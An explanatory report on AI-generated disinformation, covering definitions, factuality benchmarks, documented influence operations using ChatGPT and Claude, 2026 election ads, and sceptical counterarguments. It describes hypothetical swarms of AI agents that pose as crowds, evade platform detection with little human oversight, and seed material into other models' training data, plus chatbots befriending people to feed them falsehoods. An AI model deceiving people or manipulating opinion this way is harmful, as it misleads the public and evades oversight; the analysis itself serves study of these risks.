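# AI-generated disinformation and what factuality benchmarks reveal about it

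## What counts as AI-generated disinformation, and what factuality tests ask

AI-generated disinformation is false or misleading text, imagery, audio or video that someone produces with a generative model to deceive people. A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of material and produces new material of the same kind. Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, write text; image and video generators make pictures and clips from a written description. These tools have made false content very cheap to produce, but researchers disagree about the effects. Some expect people to see more falsehoods and to believe them more often. Others think a shortage of falsehoods never limited their influence.

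In a separate line of research, developers and independent testers use factuality benchmarks to measure how often language models get facts wrong. Most of these benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Whether a high score is a sign that a model will behave well around false claims in general, as people sometimes assume, depends on the benchmark's questions and on how one defines disinformation.

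### Misinformation, disinformation and intent

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads to deceive. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* instead reserves "dis-information" for falsehoods that people knowingly share to cause harm, and adds "mal-information" for genuine material, often private, that people make public to do damage. The European Union's code of conduct for online platforms uses a wider definition that includes falsehoods spread for economic gain. Someone who runs a channel of AI-generated doctors purely for advertising money is therefore producing disinformation under the EU definition, but arguably not under the Council of Europe's.

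AI-generated content is anything that a generative model wholly or mainly produced, whether true or false. The term covers an accurate news summary from a chatbot but not a lie that someone typed by hand. A good deal of false imagery involves no generator. Miscaptioned media, for which the American fact-checking site Snopes has a specific rating, are authentic photographs or clips that someone presents with a false description. In October 2026 a clip of jostled passengers circulated as footage from inside a high-speed train moments before a fatal crash at Urda, in Spain. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Moments Before 2026 Train Crash In Urda, Spain* (2026) showed that a passenger had posted it on Facebook in February 2020. The following month, according to Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026), people shared an old clip of moving red lights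 as evidence of an incident at a US air base in Suffolk.

Intent is the hard part of the definition, because the same post can pass unchanged from someone who invented it to someone who sincerely believes it. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Gosport Anti-Immigration Protest Is AI-Generated* (2026) describes a video that showed a crowd in the English town of Gosport chanting "Deport". The video's caption carried an AI label, and Gosport had seen real anti-immigration protests. The clip doesn't show whether the maker wanted to fool people and added the label as cover, meant to illustrate something that had really happened, or just wanted views.

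To establish intent, investigators need evidence from outside the single post, such as payments, instructions, or a pattern across many accounts. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers identify fake personas by small signs such as a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. A study that samples thousands of isolated posts lacks such evidence. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, which estimates how much false content users see on six large platforms, therefore uses the compound "mis/disinformation" throughout. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a Google-led survey of 135,838 fact-checks, collected no information on intent and called everything misinformation. Most published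 figures about "AI disinformation" therefore count false content whose makers' motives are unknown, so "false content" is the safer term.

Studies also differ in what they count as "AI-generated". Dufour and colleagues counted an image as AI if a generator had made all or part of it. Science Feedback's fact-checkers looked only for synthetic images and video, because AI text is much harder to recognise by eye. Their count therefore leaves out false articles written by language models.

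### From production to action

Suppose someone invents the claim that tonic water protects children from measles. It sounds plausible at first because tonic water contains quinine, which is a medicine, though for malaria. The claim has to get through five stages to do harm.

1. Production: someone writes the post, or makes a video of a nurse explaining it.
2. Distribution: someone publishes it, in a parents' group for instance, and others or the platform's ranking system pass it on.
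3. Exposure: parents actually see it.
4. Belief: some of those parents come to think it true.
5. Action: some of the believers put off a vaccination.

A little arithmetic shows where the cost of production enters. The number of parents who act is

$$A = V \times b \times a$$

where $V$ is the number who see the claim, $b$ the share of those whom it convinces, and $a$ the share of the convinced who act on it. Say the inventor writes ten versions by hand, 2,000 parents see at least one of them, 5% believe it and a tenth of the believers act. (All these numbers are made up.) That gives 100 believers and ten skipped or delayed vaccinations. Now a language model turns out 1,000 versions for the same money. If the new versions land in the same groups and compete for the attention of the same 2,000 parents, $V$ hasn't moved and the answer is still ten. Production cost does not appear in the formula.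 It can matter only by way of the other terms: if the extra versions reach new people, or better versions convince a larger share, or the claim turns up so often that repetition itself convinces.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the main constraint is the cost of reaching people, which generative AI barely changes. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that generated text could also make the later stages easier. Platforms often catch campaigns because their accounts repeat the same wording, so a model that phrases every post differently could help the accounts stay up longer. A model can also write idiomatically for a propagandist who doesn't know the audience's language well. Both mechanisms are possible in principle, but the size of their effects has to be measured because the algebra can't determine it.

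The five stages also leave out two effects that don't require anyone to believe the false claim. Goldstein and colleagues note that some operations aim only to distract, by crowding out a story that is awkward for the operator, and that a campaign can erode trust in credible sources without changing anybody's view on its subject. Both effects still require people to see the campaign's content, so exposure remains a bottleneck.

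Evidence about one stage is weak evidence about the next. Clicks and shares show that people engaged with a post, but Goldstein and colleagues call them inadequate proxies for influence. They cite a study of Twitter users in late 2017, which found that interacting with accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit, had no substantial effect on political attitudes. Effects at the later stages can sometimes be observed. In 2016 the same agency used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and people turned up to both. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the story that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed it. Human writers produced both campaigns, and neither shows what a larger volume of text would have added.

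### Four properties of a language model

A language model can enter this chain at several points, such as by writing the post about tonic water or by answering a worried parent who asks whether the post is true. At least four properties of the model affect what happens then, and people often conflate them when they call a model "truthful" or "factual". Knowing a fact here means only reliably giving the right answer when asked.

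| Property | Example prompt | A good response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing a fact | "Which disease is quinine used to treat?" | Malaria |
| Declining to write a falsehood | "Write a Facebook post, as a nurse, telling parents that tonic water protects children from measles." | Declines, and perhaps offers an accurate post about measles |
| Correcting a falsehood the user brings | "My daughter sat next to a child with measles. How much tonic water should I give her?" | Explains that tonic water does nothing against measles, and advises calling a doctor |
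| Judging whether a claim or image is genuine | "Here is a photo of a hospital notice recommending tonic water for measles. Is it real?" | Weighs the evidence for and against, and admits it if the evidence doesn't settle the matter |

Factuality benchmarks mostly test the first row because the question has one short answer, and a grader can check thousands of such answers quickly. Some benchmarks instead test grounding, which is whether documents supplied by the tester support each statement in an answer. Some also give credit for abstention, when the model says that it doesn't know. Abstention differs from the refusal in the second row because a model that refuses could produce the text, whereas a model that abstains lacks the answer or has been trained to be cautious about giving it.

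A model that is strong in one row may be weak in the others. A model that knows medicine can still write the nurse's post, and its knowledge may even help, since the true detail about quinine makes the false claim sound sensible. Whether the model declines depends on how its developer trained it to treat such requests, and on any filters around it. To correct the parent, the model needs medical knowledge, but it must also challenge a premise the parent didn't ask about, when it would be easier to suggest a glass a day. For the hospital notice, stored facts can show that the advice is wrong, but to tell whether a hospital really put up the sign, the model would need to find where the photo came from or detect signs of manipulation in the image.

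Goldstein and colleagues draw similar distinctions when they group possible countermeasures by stage, with different people carrying out the work at each one. They put making models more "fact-sensitive" under model design, usage restrictions under model access, and AI tools that help consumers under belief formation.

The first two rows also show the difference between two kinds of false output. A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces by accident when the user wanted a true one, while a falsehood on request is one the user asked for, so producing it is not an error. A factuality benchmark tests for hallucinations and contains no requests for lies, so a model could answer every question correctly and still write the tonic-water post for anyone who asks.

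The disinformation researcher Kate Starbird drew the same distinction in Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation*. Generative AI produces plausible text with little regard for accuracy, and it also makes deliberate campaigns cheap to run. Her third concern falls between the two. Manipulators may plant material where models will take it in, so that a chatbot later repeats it to someone who asked an honest question. Neither the user nor the chatbot is trying to deceive anyone, but whoever planted the material is. Simon, Altay and Mercier list accidental falsehoods separately from deliberate ones and mostly set them aside. They saw no clear way for well-meaning users to spread mistakes far enough to endanger society, though they expected some people with little online experience to be misled.

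A falsehood written on request is not always disinformation. A novelist may need a quack's sales pitch, and a teacher may want ten fake headlines for a class exercise. Disinformation can match these texts word for word, so developers deciding what a model should refuse also face the problem of intent.

### From GPT-2 to video generators

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and withheld it from the public. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk that people might use such a system to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. GPT-2 wrote poorly by later standards. It produced reasonable samples about half the time on topics common in its training data, and it sometimes described fires burning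 under water.

OpenAI first published a much smaller version, with 117 million parameters. In May 2019 it set out a policy of staged release, in which it would release larger versions at intervals while people studied the effects of the earlier ones. That month it released a version with 345 million parameters to everyone and shared the two largest with partners in AI and security. Releasing all four sizes took nine months. OpenAI had said from the start that other researchers could reproduce the work. The delay was meant to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what it wanted to publish.

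Staged release works only while the developer controls the model. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, the parameter values that let people run a model on their own machines. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Once users have the weights, a developer's usage rules are very hard to enforce.

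ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and warnings in 2023 reached a far larger audience than the GPT-2 debate had. In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues judged with high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations, but called much of their analysis speculative. The press was less cautious. Axios reported an estimate that AI-generated content could soon make up 99% or more of all information on the internet. Simon, Altay and Mercier, who thought the fears were overblown, quoted one forecast of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

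Dufour and colleagues found that AI images were rare among fact-checked claims until the spring of 2023, well after heavy press coverage had begun, and then rose sharply. Simple methods, mainly putting an image in a false context, were still the majority when data collection ended that November, before video generators came into wide use. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) counted AI-made or AI-altered content in 252 of 1,605 European fact-checks in December 2025, a record share, and in 210 of 1,361 in June 2026, a share almost as high. EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) classes all of these as disinformation, but gives a craze for AI-generated "fan cams" of the men's football World Cup as the probable cause of the June rise. Many of these were sexualised, and their makers may not have meant to deceive anyone.

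## The case that generative AI makes false content more harmful

If production cost matters only through its effect on exposure, belief and action, anyone who expects generative AI to do serious harm has to explain how cheap text or video changes them. Goldstein and colleagues did this for machine-written text, which they thought could lead to "highly scalable—and perhaps even highly persuasive—campaigns". They left out images and video, partly because other researchers had already studied those more and partly because machine-written text seemed especially hard to recognise. They sorted the likely changes using a scheme by the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates a campaign's actors, behaviour and content.

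### Actors, tactics and content

A covert campaign needs writers, preferably ones who know the target country, and the cost of hiring them deters some would-be propagandists. Goldstein and colleagues expected that as AI lowered this cost, propagandists would become more numerous and varied. They also expected firms that run campaigns for hire to become more important, because a firm that automates its writing gains an advantage over one that doesn't.

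Some existing tactics, such as testing messages across several platforms, would become cheaper. More interestingly, Goldstein and colleagues suggested that language models could make one-to-one persuasion practical on a large scale, with chatbots that tailor each reply to the person they are talking to. A post takes the same work to write whether ten people read it or ten million, so a successful post took little labour per reader even before language models. In a private exchange, the propagandist has to answer what the other person has just written and can't reuse that reply on the next target, so the work of writing limits how many people a campaign can reach.

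Their prediction about content, that its wording would be more idiomatic and varied, is modest because a model only has to write better than a propagandist who is foreign to the audience. That is easier than writing better than a skilled native speaker.

Much depended on questions that Goldstein and colleagues left open in their January 2023 report. One was when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public, which ChatGPT's release had more or less settled by the time the report came out. Another was whether propagandists would use general-purpose models or adapt their own, for example by further training a small model on data about which posts get a response. The cases that AI companies have published since then involve the companies' own general-purpose products. These cases are weak evidence of what propagandists prefer, because a company sees only what happens on its own service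 and would miss anyone running a downloaded model on private hardware.

By 2025 some officials were saying the change had already happened. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters that operators could now work "at a speed, at a scale that we've never seen before". Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes the remark and also reports on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which suggest that it relies on generative models for influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who wrote the 2023 report with Goldstein, describes more recent examples. Iranian state propagandists used Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to produce articles. DiResta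 accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

### Simulated agreement

A newer argument puts less weight on the text and more on the apparent number of people behind it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, are a group of 22 that includes computer scientists, psychologists and the journalist Maria Ressa. They warn of "swarms" of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act over many steps. By their definition, the agents in a malicious swarm

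- keep persistent identities and memories,
- coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content,
- adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's replies,
- need very little human oversight, and
- can work across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts relied on repetition, rigid scripts and manually set schedules. Platforms catch them by looking for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. Personas with their own slang, profile pictures and posting rhythms would show fewer such similarities. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to run very large numbers of small experiments, keep the versions that get a response, and stay in a community for months or years.

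The main harm Schroeder and colleagues foresee is what they call synthetic consensus. AI-run personas settle in communities that have little to do with one another, express the same view in each community's way of speaking, and like posts that agree with it. Real members then see that many unconnected people seem to think the same thing. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people revise their opinions more in response to what their peers appear to believe than in response to evidence.

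A small calculation shows why this could work even if no single message is persuasive. Take a parent who gives the claim that tonic water protects against measles a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose that the parent treats an endorsement from a stranger as slightly likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, by a factor $L$. After $k$ independent endorsements, Bayes' rule gives

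$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L^{k}$$

With $L = 1.5$ (an invented figure), one endorsement raises the parent's confidence from 10% to about 14%, a small effect. Ten endorsements multiply the odds by about 58 and raise it to 86%. But this calculation is right only if the ten strangers reached their views independently. If one operator wrote all ten posts, together they count as one endorsement at most, and the parent's confidence should not have risen above 14%. The operator gains because the parent miscounts the sources, so the quality of the writing matters little as long as the personas pass for different people.

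In the earlier formula, personas that pass for dozens of different parents could raise the share $b$ who believe the claim even if the audience $V$ stays the same. But each parent has to see several of the personas, which is harder to arrange than a single view. The result also depends heavily on how much weight people give to strangers online. With $L = 1.05$, ten endorsements take the parent only to 15%.

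The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign is an awkward precedent for Schroeder and colleagues' argument. They note that 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take this as an example of the limits on cost, pace and experimentation in operations that people run by hand, which AI could remove. This implies that the old campaigns failed to move opinion partly because they were so laborious, which seems too hasty a conclusion. If a campaign's posts mostly reach the same 1% of users, more posts from the same accounts will mostly reach them too. Personas that first worked their way into new communities might do better, but that is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues themselves call the harms conditional and say that a great deal depends on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

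Some of the harms they list don't require anyone to believe anything false. A swarm could flood a journalist or politician with seemingly spontaneous abuse until the target withdraws from public life. It could also fill the web with material meant to end up in other models' training data, a tactic they already see in the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. Some operators might even welcome being caught, since news of fake accounts gives people a reason to suspect real ones.

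Full swarms were still a prospect in the autumn of 2026. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Mali and Ethiopia, describes their capabilities as "emerging rather than entrenched" and calls for research into which observable signs would identify a swarm. But parts of the method are already in use. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes ChatGPT users who supplied content to Rybar, a pro-Russian media group. They sometimes also generated batches of short comments, which then appeared on X and Telegram under accounts that seemed to belong to people in different parts of the world. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the Orlando broadcaster WDBO, some of the groups involved created hundreds of accounts posing as ordinary people and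 used them to push one political view over a week. Anthropic outlined nine such cases, which originated in places ranging from Russia and Turkey to South Asia and Africa.

In these cases a few operators posed as a crowd, as Schroeder and colleagues feared, but propagandists did that before generative AI too. Demand for fake agreement is certainly high. Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Manufactured debate*, examined at least 17.5 million comments on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of nine European news outlets and found systematic manipulation, especially about Iran. Simple bots can also post comments, so the finding is better evidence of that demand than of AI's role in meeting it.

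Using AI to simulate a crowd of posters also doesn't reliably attract an audience. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. Ease of production can't explain the difference, since the posts had a common origin, but the publishing account, the timing or the platform's ranking might.

### Invented reporters and a real think tank

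AI companies can spot a disinformation campaign early. Anthropic said it may notice one on Claude "while the operation is still being built", before any platform has posts to examine. But the company can observe the drafting far better than it can observe the readers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns. The Iranian one, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", used seven invented journalists who were presented as coming from the United States and other Western countries. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen small to medium outlets, most of which cover international affairs and the Middle East. The articles dated from July 2025 to October 2026 and became more frequent after war broke out between the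 US and Iran. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* (2026) reported that the operators used ChatGPT to edit the articles and pitch them to editors. They also generated social media comments about the war.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* report, OpenAI credited AI with giving such operators scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability. For the articles, fluency and editing probably mattered more than scale. A hundred articles in about 15 months, under seven names, is roughly one per name per month, which a single busy freelancer could manage. The operators needed prose and pitches that an editor abroad would accept, and they got them. This is good evidence for Goldstein and colleagues' claim that models help people who write for a foreign audience. It also shows one way around the problem of distribution, since a published article reaches the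 outlet's readers and benefits from its reputation.

When fluent prose removes clues such as misused idioms, investigators can still use records of where an account connects from. The biography of one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", described an American freelance writer, but X's transparency information linked the account to an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram's placed it in Iran.

The total of almost 100 articles includes syndicated copies, so the number of separate pieces may be smaller. It is weak evidence of how many people read the articles and no evidence of whether any readers changed their minds. It is also unclear how many of the articles the editors would have rejected had they been written without ChatGPT's help. Every article deceived readers about its author, but an article with an invented byline can contain accurate reporting or plain opinion, so the total is not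 a count of false stories.

The Russian campaign, "Dark Clark", fits the case for AI-driven harm less well. Its operators used a fabricated identity to control a Latin American body called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center recruited local people, who apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians. These employees produced most of the center's original content. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. OpenAI called the campaign the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years.

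Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, adds that OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5 of the six-level Breakout Scale, which researchers use to describe how far an operation has spread. It was the first campaign OpenAI had disrupted at that level. An earlier Russian front, an institute called IBI, published an index of national "sovereignty". OpenAI found that its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute's articles. Most of the posts got few views, and OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. (IBI has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.) The campaign that relied on human researchers therefore seems to have spread much further than the one that relied on a model for its public posts. However, two cases are too few to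 establish a pattern, and the scale measures spread rather than belief. Some of what OpenAI knows about Dark Clark also comes from operators' reports to a superior about their successes, which they had reason to exaggerate.

### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Political advertisers can buy an audience instead of relying on an algorithm or an editor to provide one. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported on 4 September that the project had identified at least 164 US political ads generated or enhanced with AI, on which sponsors had spent just under $80 million. In May, the project had found 33 such ads and about $20 million in spending. Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups sponsored 80% of the September total, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%.

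The researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer and had their own staff flag suspicious visuals. They are sure that these methods miss a good deal, since no federal rule requires a disclaimer. Michael Franz, a director of the Wesleyan Media Project, explained in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that they catch the obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses. The rise since May is therefore hard to interpret. Campaigns were surely using more AI, but they also spend more as an election approaches, and the staff had four more months to find ads.

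The $80 million total covers any ad in which AI generated or enhanced the content, whether or not the ad is false. An ad with a synthetic background and an accurate account of an opponent's voting record would count. Some of the other ads are caricature. In Texas, The Texas Tribune (2026) found candidates using AI to mock their opponents and dramatise attacks. Franz's example of an obvious deepfake shows a Republican candidate for governor of Maine with a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. Few viewers would mistake that for news footage, though some might come away thinking the candidate had taken money.

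Other ads are harder to classify as satire or deception. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six with AI-generated content about James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. In one, a lifelike Talarico appears to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found that the events in the ads never happened. Viewers who recognise the mockery will see the ad as satire, but others may believe that Talarico said those words.

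The presence or absence of an AI disclaimer doesn't show whether an ad is deceptive. In the September count, 69% of the ads, accounting for 78% of the spending, did not disclose the use of AI. An unlabelled ad may be accurate or plainly a joke, and viewers who see a label on an invented quotation learn how the sponsor made the clip but not what the candidate really thinks.

The spending makes it likely that a great many people saw these ads, while there is no similar evidence for the Iranian articles. But the same money would have bought as much exposure for an ad with actors. Testing whether using AI added any harm would require showing the synthetic Talarico to one group of voters and the same attack without him to a comparable group, then asking both what they believe he said.

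## The case that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown

Researchers who think these fears are exaggerated accept that generative AI has made false content cheap to produce, but they deny that cost was what limited misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier made this case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They considered whether AI might increase the quantity, quality and personalization of misinformation. There was little evidence yet about AI in elections, so they relied on older research into online news, persuasion and advertising. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results.

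### Quantity

A larger supply of misinformation increases consumption only if misinformation was scarce before or people wanted more than they could find. Simon, Altay and Mercier think neither is true. Misinformation is rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users have no special access to misinformation, but they tend to distrust institutions or be strongly partisan, which makes them more likely to seek it out. Conspiracy theories are similarly easy to find online in almost every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt ones.

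People's attention is also limited, so a new false post must compete with everything else they could read. In the formula from the tonic-water example, the audience $V$ hardly grows however many versions the inventor posts. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that the extra harm from misinformation "has a ceiling".

This argument works for readers who can ignore what they don't want, but not for people who have to deal with whatever arrives. Another participant in the same survey described open-source software projects struggling with false bug reports from AI. Volunteers who maintain these projects have to check each report to find the real ones, so their limited attention makes a large number of false reports more harmful. Newsrooms that verify tips from the public may face the same problem.

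Supply may also matter where little reliable material exists. Simon and Altay concede that AI-generated content could have a stronger impact in such "data voids", but they see no reason why it would outperform authentic content. That comparison seems misplaced, since a data void has hardly any authentic content. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they can't rule out larger effects elsewhere.

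Evidence that propagandists have increased their output does less to weaken the argument, because the sceptics had allowed for a larger supply of misinformation but doubted that people would consume more as a result. *Echoes of Doubt* qualifies the sceptics' view with such evidence, citing a 2025 study by Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren in which generative AI increased the scale of certain propaganda efforts.

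### Quality

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that producers of misinformation could already add the realistic images or scientific tone that might make AI-generated falsehoods more convincing. Photoshop has long let people make an invented scene look real, but many still prefer a crude crop or an old photograph with a new caption. Simon and Altay say this material is "good enough" because its audience mainly wants support for a story it already accepts. A very polished video can even seem less authentic than a rough one.

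AI can also improve accurate journalism. Simon, Altay and Mercier therefore argue that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the scales. Some algebra shows where numbers of this size come from. Let $x$ be the share of people's news that is misinformation, and suppose that AI raises their consumption of misinformation by a proportion $g_m$ and of reliable news by $g_r$. The two kinds gain equally when

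$$x\,g_m = (1-x)\,g_r, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{g_m}{g_r} = \frac{1-x}{x}$$

If misinformation makes up 5% of the news people consume, the ratio is 19. If it makes up 1%, the ratio is 99.

However, this is a poor test of harm, because it lets any accurate article cancel out any false one. A parent who reads 99 accurate reports about football and interest rates, and one post recommending tonic water for measles, is not protected by the accurate reports. Misinformation can also do damage without growing fast enough to meet this test. If AI raised the consumption of misinformation by 50% and of reliable news by 10%, the ratio of the two increases would be only five, but people would still be consuming 50% more misinformation.

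Simon and Altay's better argument is about sources. They point out that a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a high-quality one shared by an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to authenticate it. Even if AI improves the user's video, it can hardly improve the user's reputation. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, and Simon and Altay ask why AI-generated content from anyone else should confuse these people.

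One answer is that people with a reputation also share fakes. In March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, describe it as one of hundreds of such videos on X during the conflict with Iran and say tens of thousands of people watched it. Some AI content now comes from official accounts. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) calls the fears about the 2024 US election "rather quaint" in a year when the president posted AI-generated images of himself as the pope on White House accounts. Few people will have mistaken those images for photographs, so the Tel Aviv video is more troubling. Still, an old clip of a different bombardment might have fooled Araud just as well.

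The sceptics disagree about the "liar's dividend", the opportunity AI gives powerful people to dismiss real recordings as fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan count it among AI's real dangers. Simon, Altay and Mercier think it depends less on technology than on partisanship and how much people already trust the person making the denial. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017, well before today's AI generators existed.

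### Personalisation

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that although a language model could write a different message for every voter, it doesn't supply the data needed to tailor the messages or the means of delivering them, and that tailoring has small effects anyway. Simon and Altay cite experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts in which political messages from GPT-4 were persuasive, but tailoring them did not make them significantly more so. Political advertising in general also has small effects. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, then ran nine more, and both times found an average effect of zero on candidate choice. Aggarwal and colleagues exposed 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout.

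These impressive studies measure votes and turnout, but misinformation primarily concerns what people believe. Simon and Altay themselves note that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs while hardly affecting how people feel about a candidate. If a correction can change a belief without changing a vote, a falsehood might do the same. In the measles example, a false belief can endanger a child even if it doesn't change anyone's vote.

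Chatbots are harder for the sceptics to dismiss than advertisements. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned in a footnote that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as speculative. Two years later, Simon and Altay cited several experiments in which conversations with language models changed people's opinions, including one that reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Conversations also weaken the objection about data, because people reveal things about themselves as they type. GPT-4 and similar models can guess a writer's location and occupation from Reddit posts.

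Simon and Altay reply that the experimenters paid people to take part, and that models may persuade mainly by giving accurate facts, although they can also cherry-pick facts to support a dubious position. They add that campaigns can still reach large audiences more easily by traditional methods. A chatbot may well persuade the people who talk to it, but distribution is again the main constraint, because a propagandist must first get people to use the chatbot.

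Some propagandists may not need to persuade anyone. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russia's operations now aim to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. Researchers at Clemson University tracked invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. If the aim is to get people talking, studies of persuasion will underestimate how well such campaigns work. But this applies to propaganda in general, and a story invented without AI could have the same effect.

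### Evidence from the 2024 elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined all 78 cases in a database of AI-generated political content that WIRED compiled during elections around the world in 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reported finding no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out typed messages. For the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case.

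This is good evidence that the best-known fakes didn't depend on AI, but it only covers the cost of making them individually. Before the New Hampshire primary, a robocall in a clone of Joe Biden's voice asked people not to vote. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. If a human impersonator had charged $300 (an invented fee), a political campaign could easily have afforded it. But a thousand different recordings would cost $1,000 with AI and $300,000 without it. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that the caller still has to reach voters and be believed, so distribution and demand still matter.

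The database also contains only cases that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many may be missing, though a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries. They classed wrong answers that chatbots gave to voters as non-deceptive because nobody meant to mislead them, so the non-deceptive cases include inaccurate information.

Legal and reputational risks may also explain why many cases are harmless. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators make their use of AI obvious or promotional to limit these risks. If the risks restrain them, deceptive uses could become more common wherever the risks decrease, even if the technology stays the same.

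Simon and Altay collected counts of AI-generated content from several countries. Some came from academic studies, others from Meta and two organisations that track misinformation, Logically Facts and the News Literacy Project.

| Source of the count | What it covered | AI-generated share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | All fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during major elections | Under 1% (political and social topics only) |
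| Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| Study in India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Study in Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers had examined | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| News Literacy Project | Examples of US election misinformation | About 6% |

Meta's figure comes from *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, where Clegg (2024) wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. Simon and Altay report it as the share of all fact-checked misinformation that AI had generated, but the numerator excludes AI-generated falsehoods on other subjects, while the denominator includes misinformation on every subject. If those topics accounted for a fifth of all fact-checked misinformation, AI could have generated almost 5% of the misinformation about them without contradicting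 Meta's figure. Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs, and the company had an interest in showing that it had the problem under control.

One objection to all these counts is that they predate good video generators. In a South African study that Simon and Altay cite, most of the AI content was poorly made videos that were easy to recognise as fabricated, which can't show how voters would respond to better ones. AI's share has grown since then, and Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts it at nearly a quarter of the British organisation's fact-checks.

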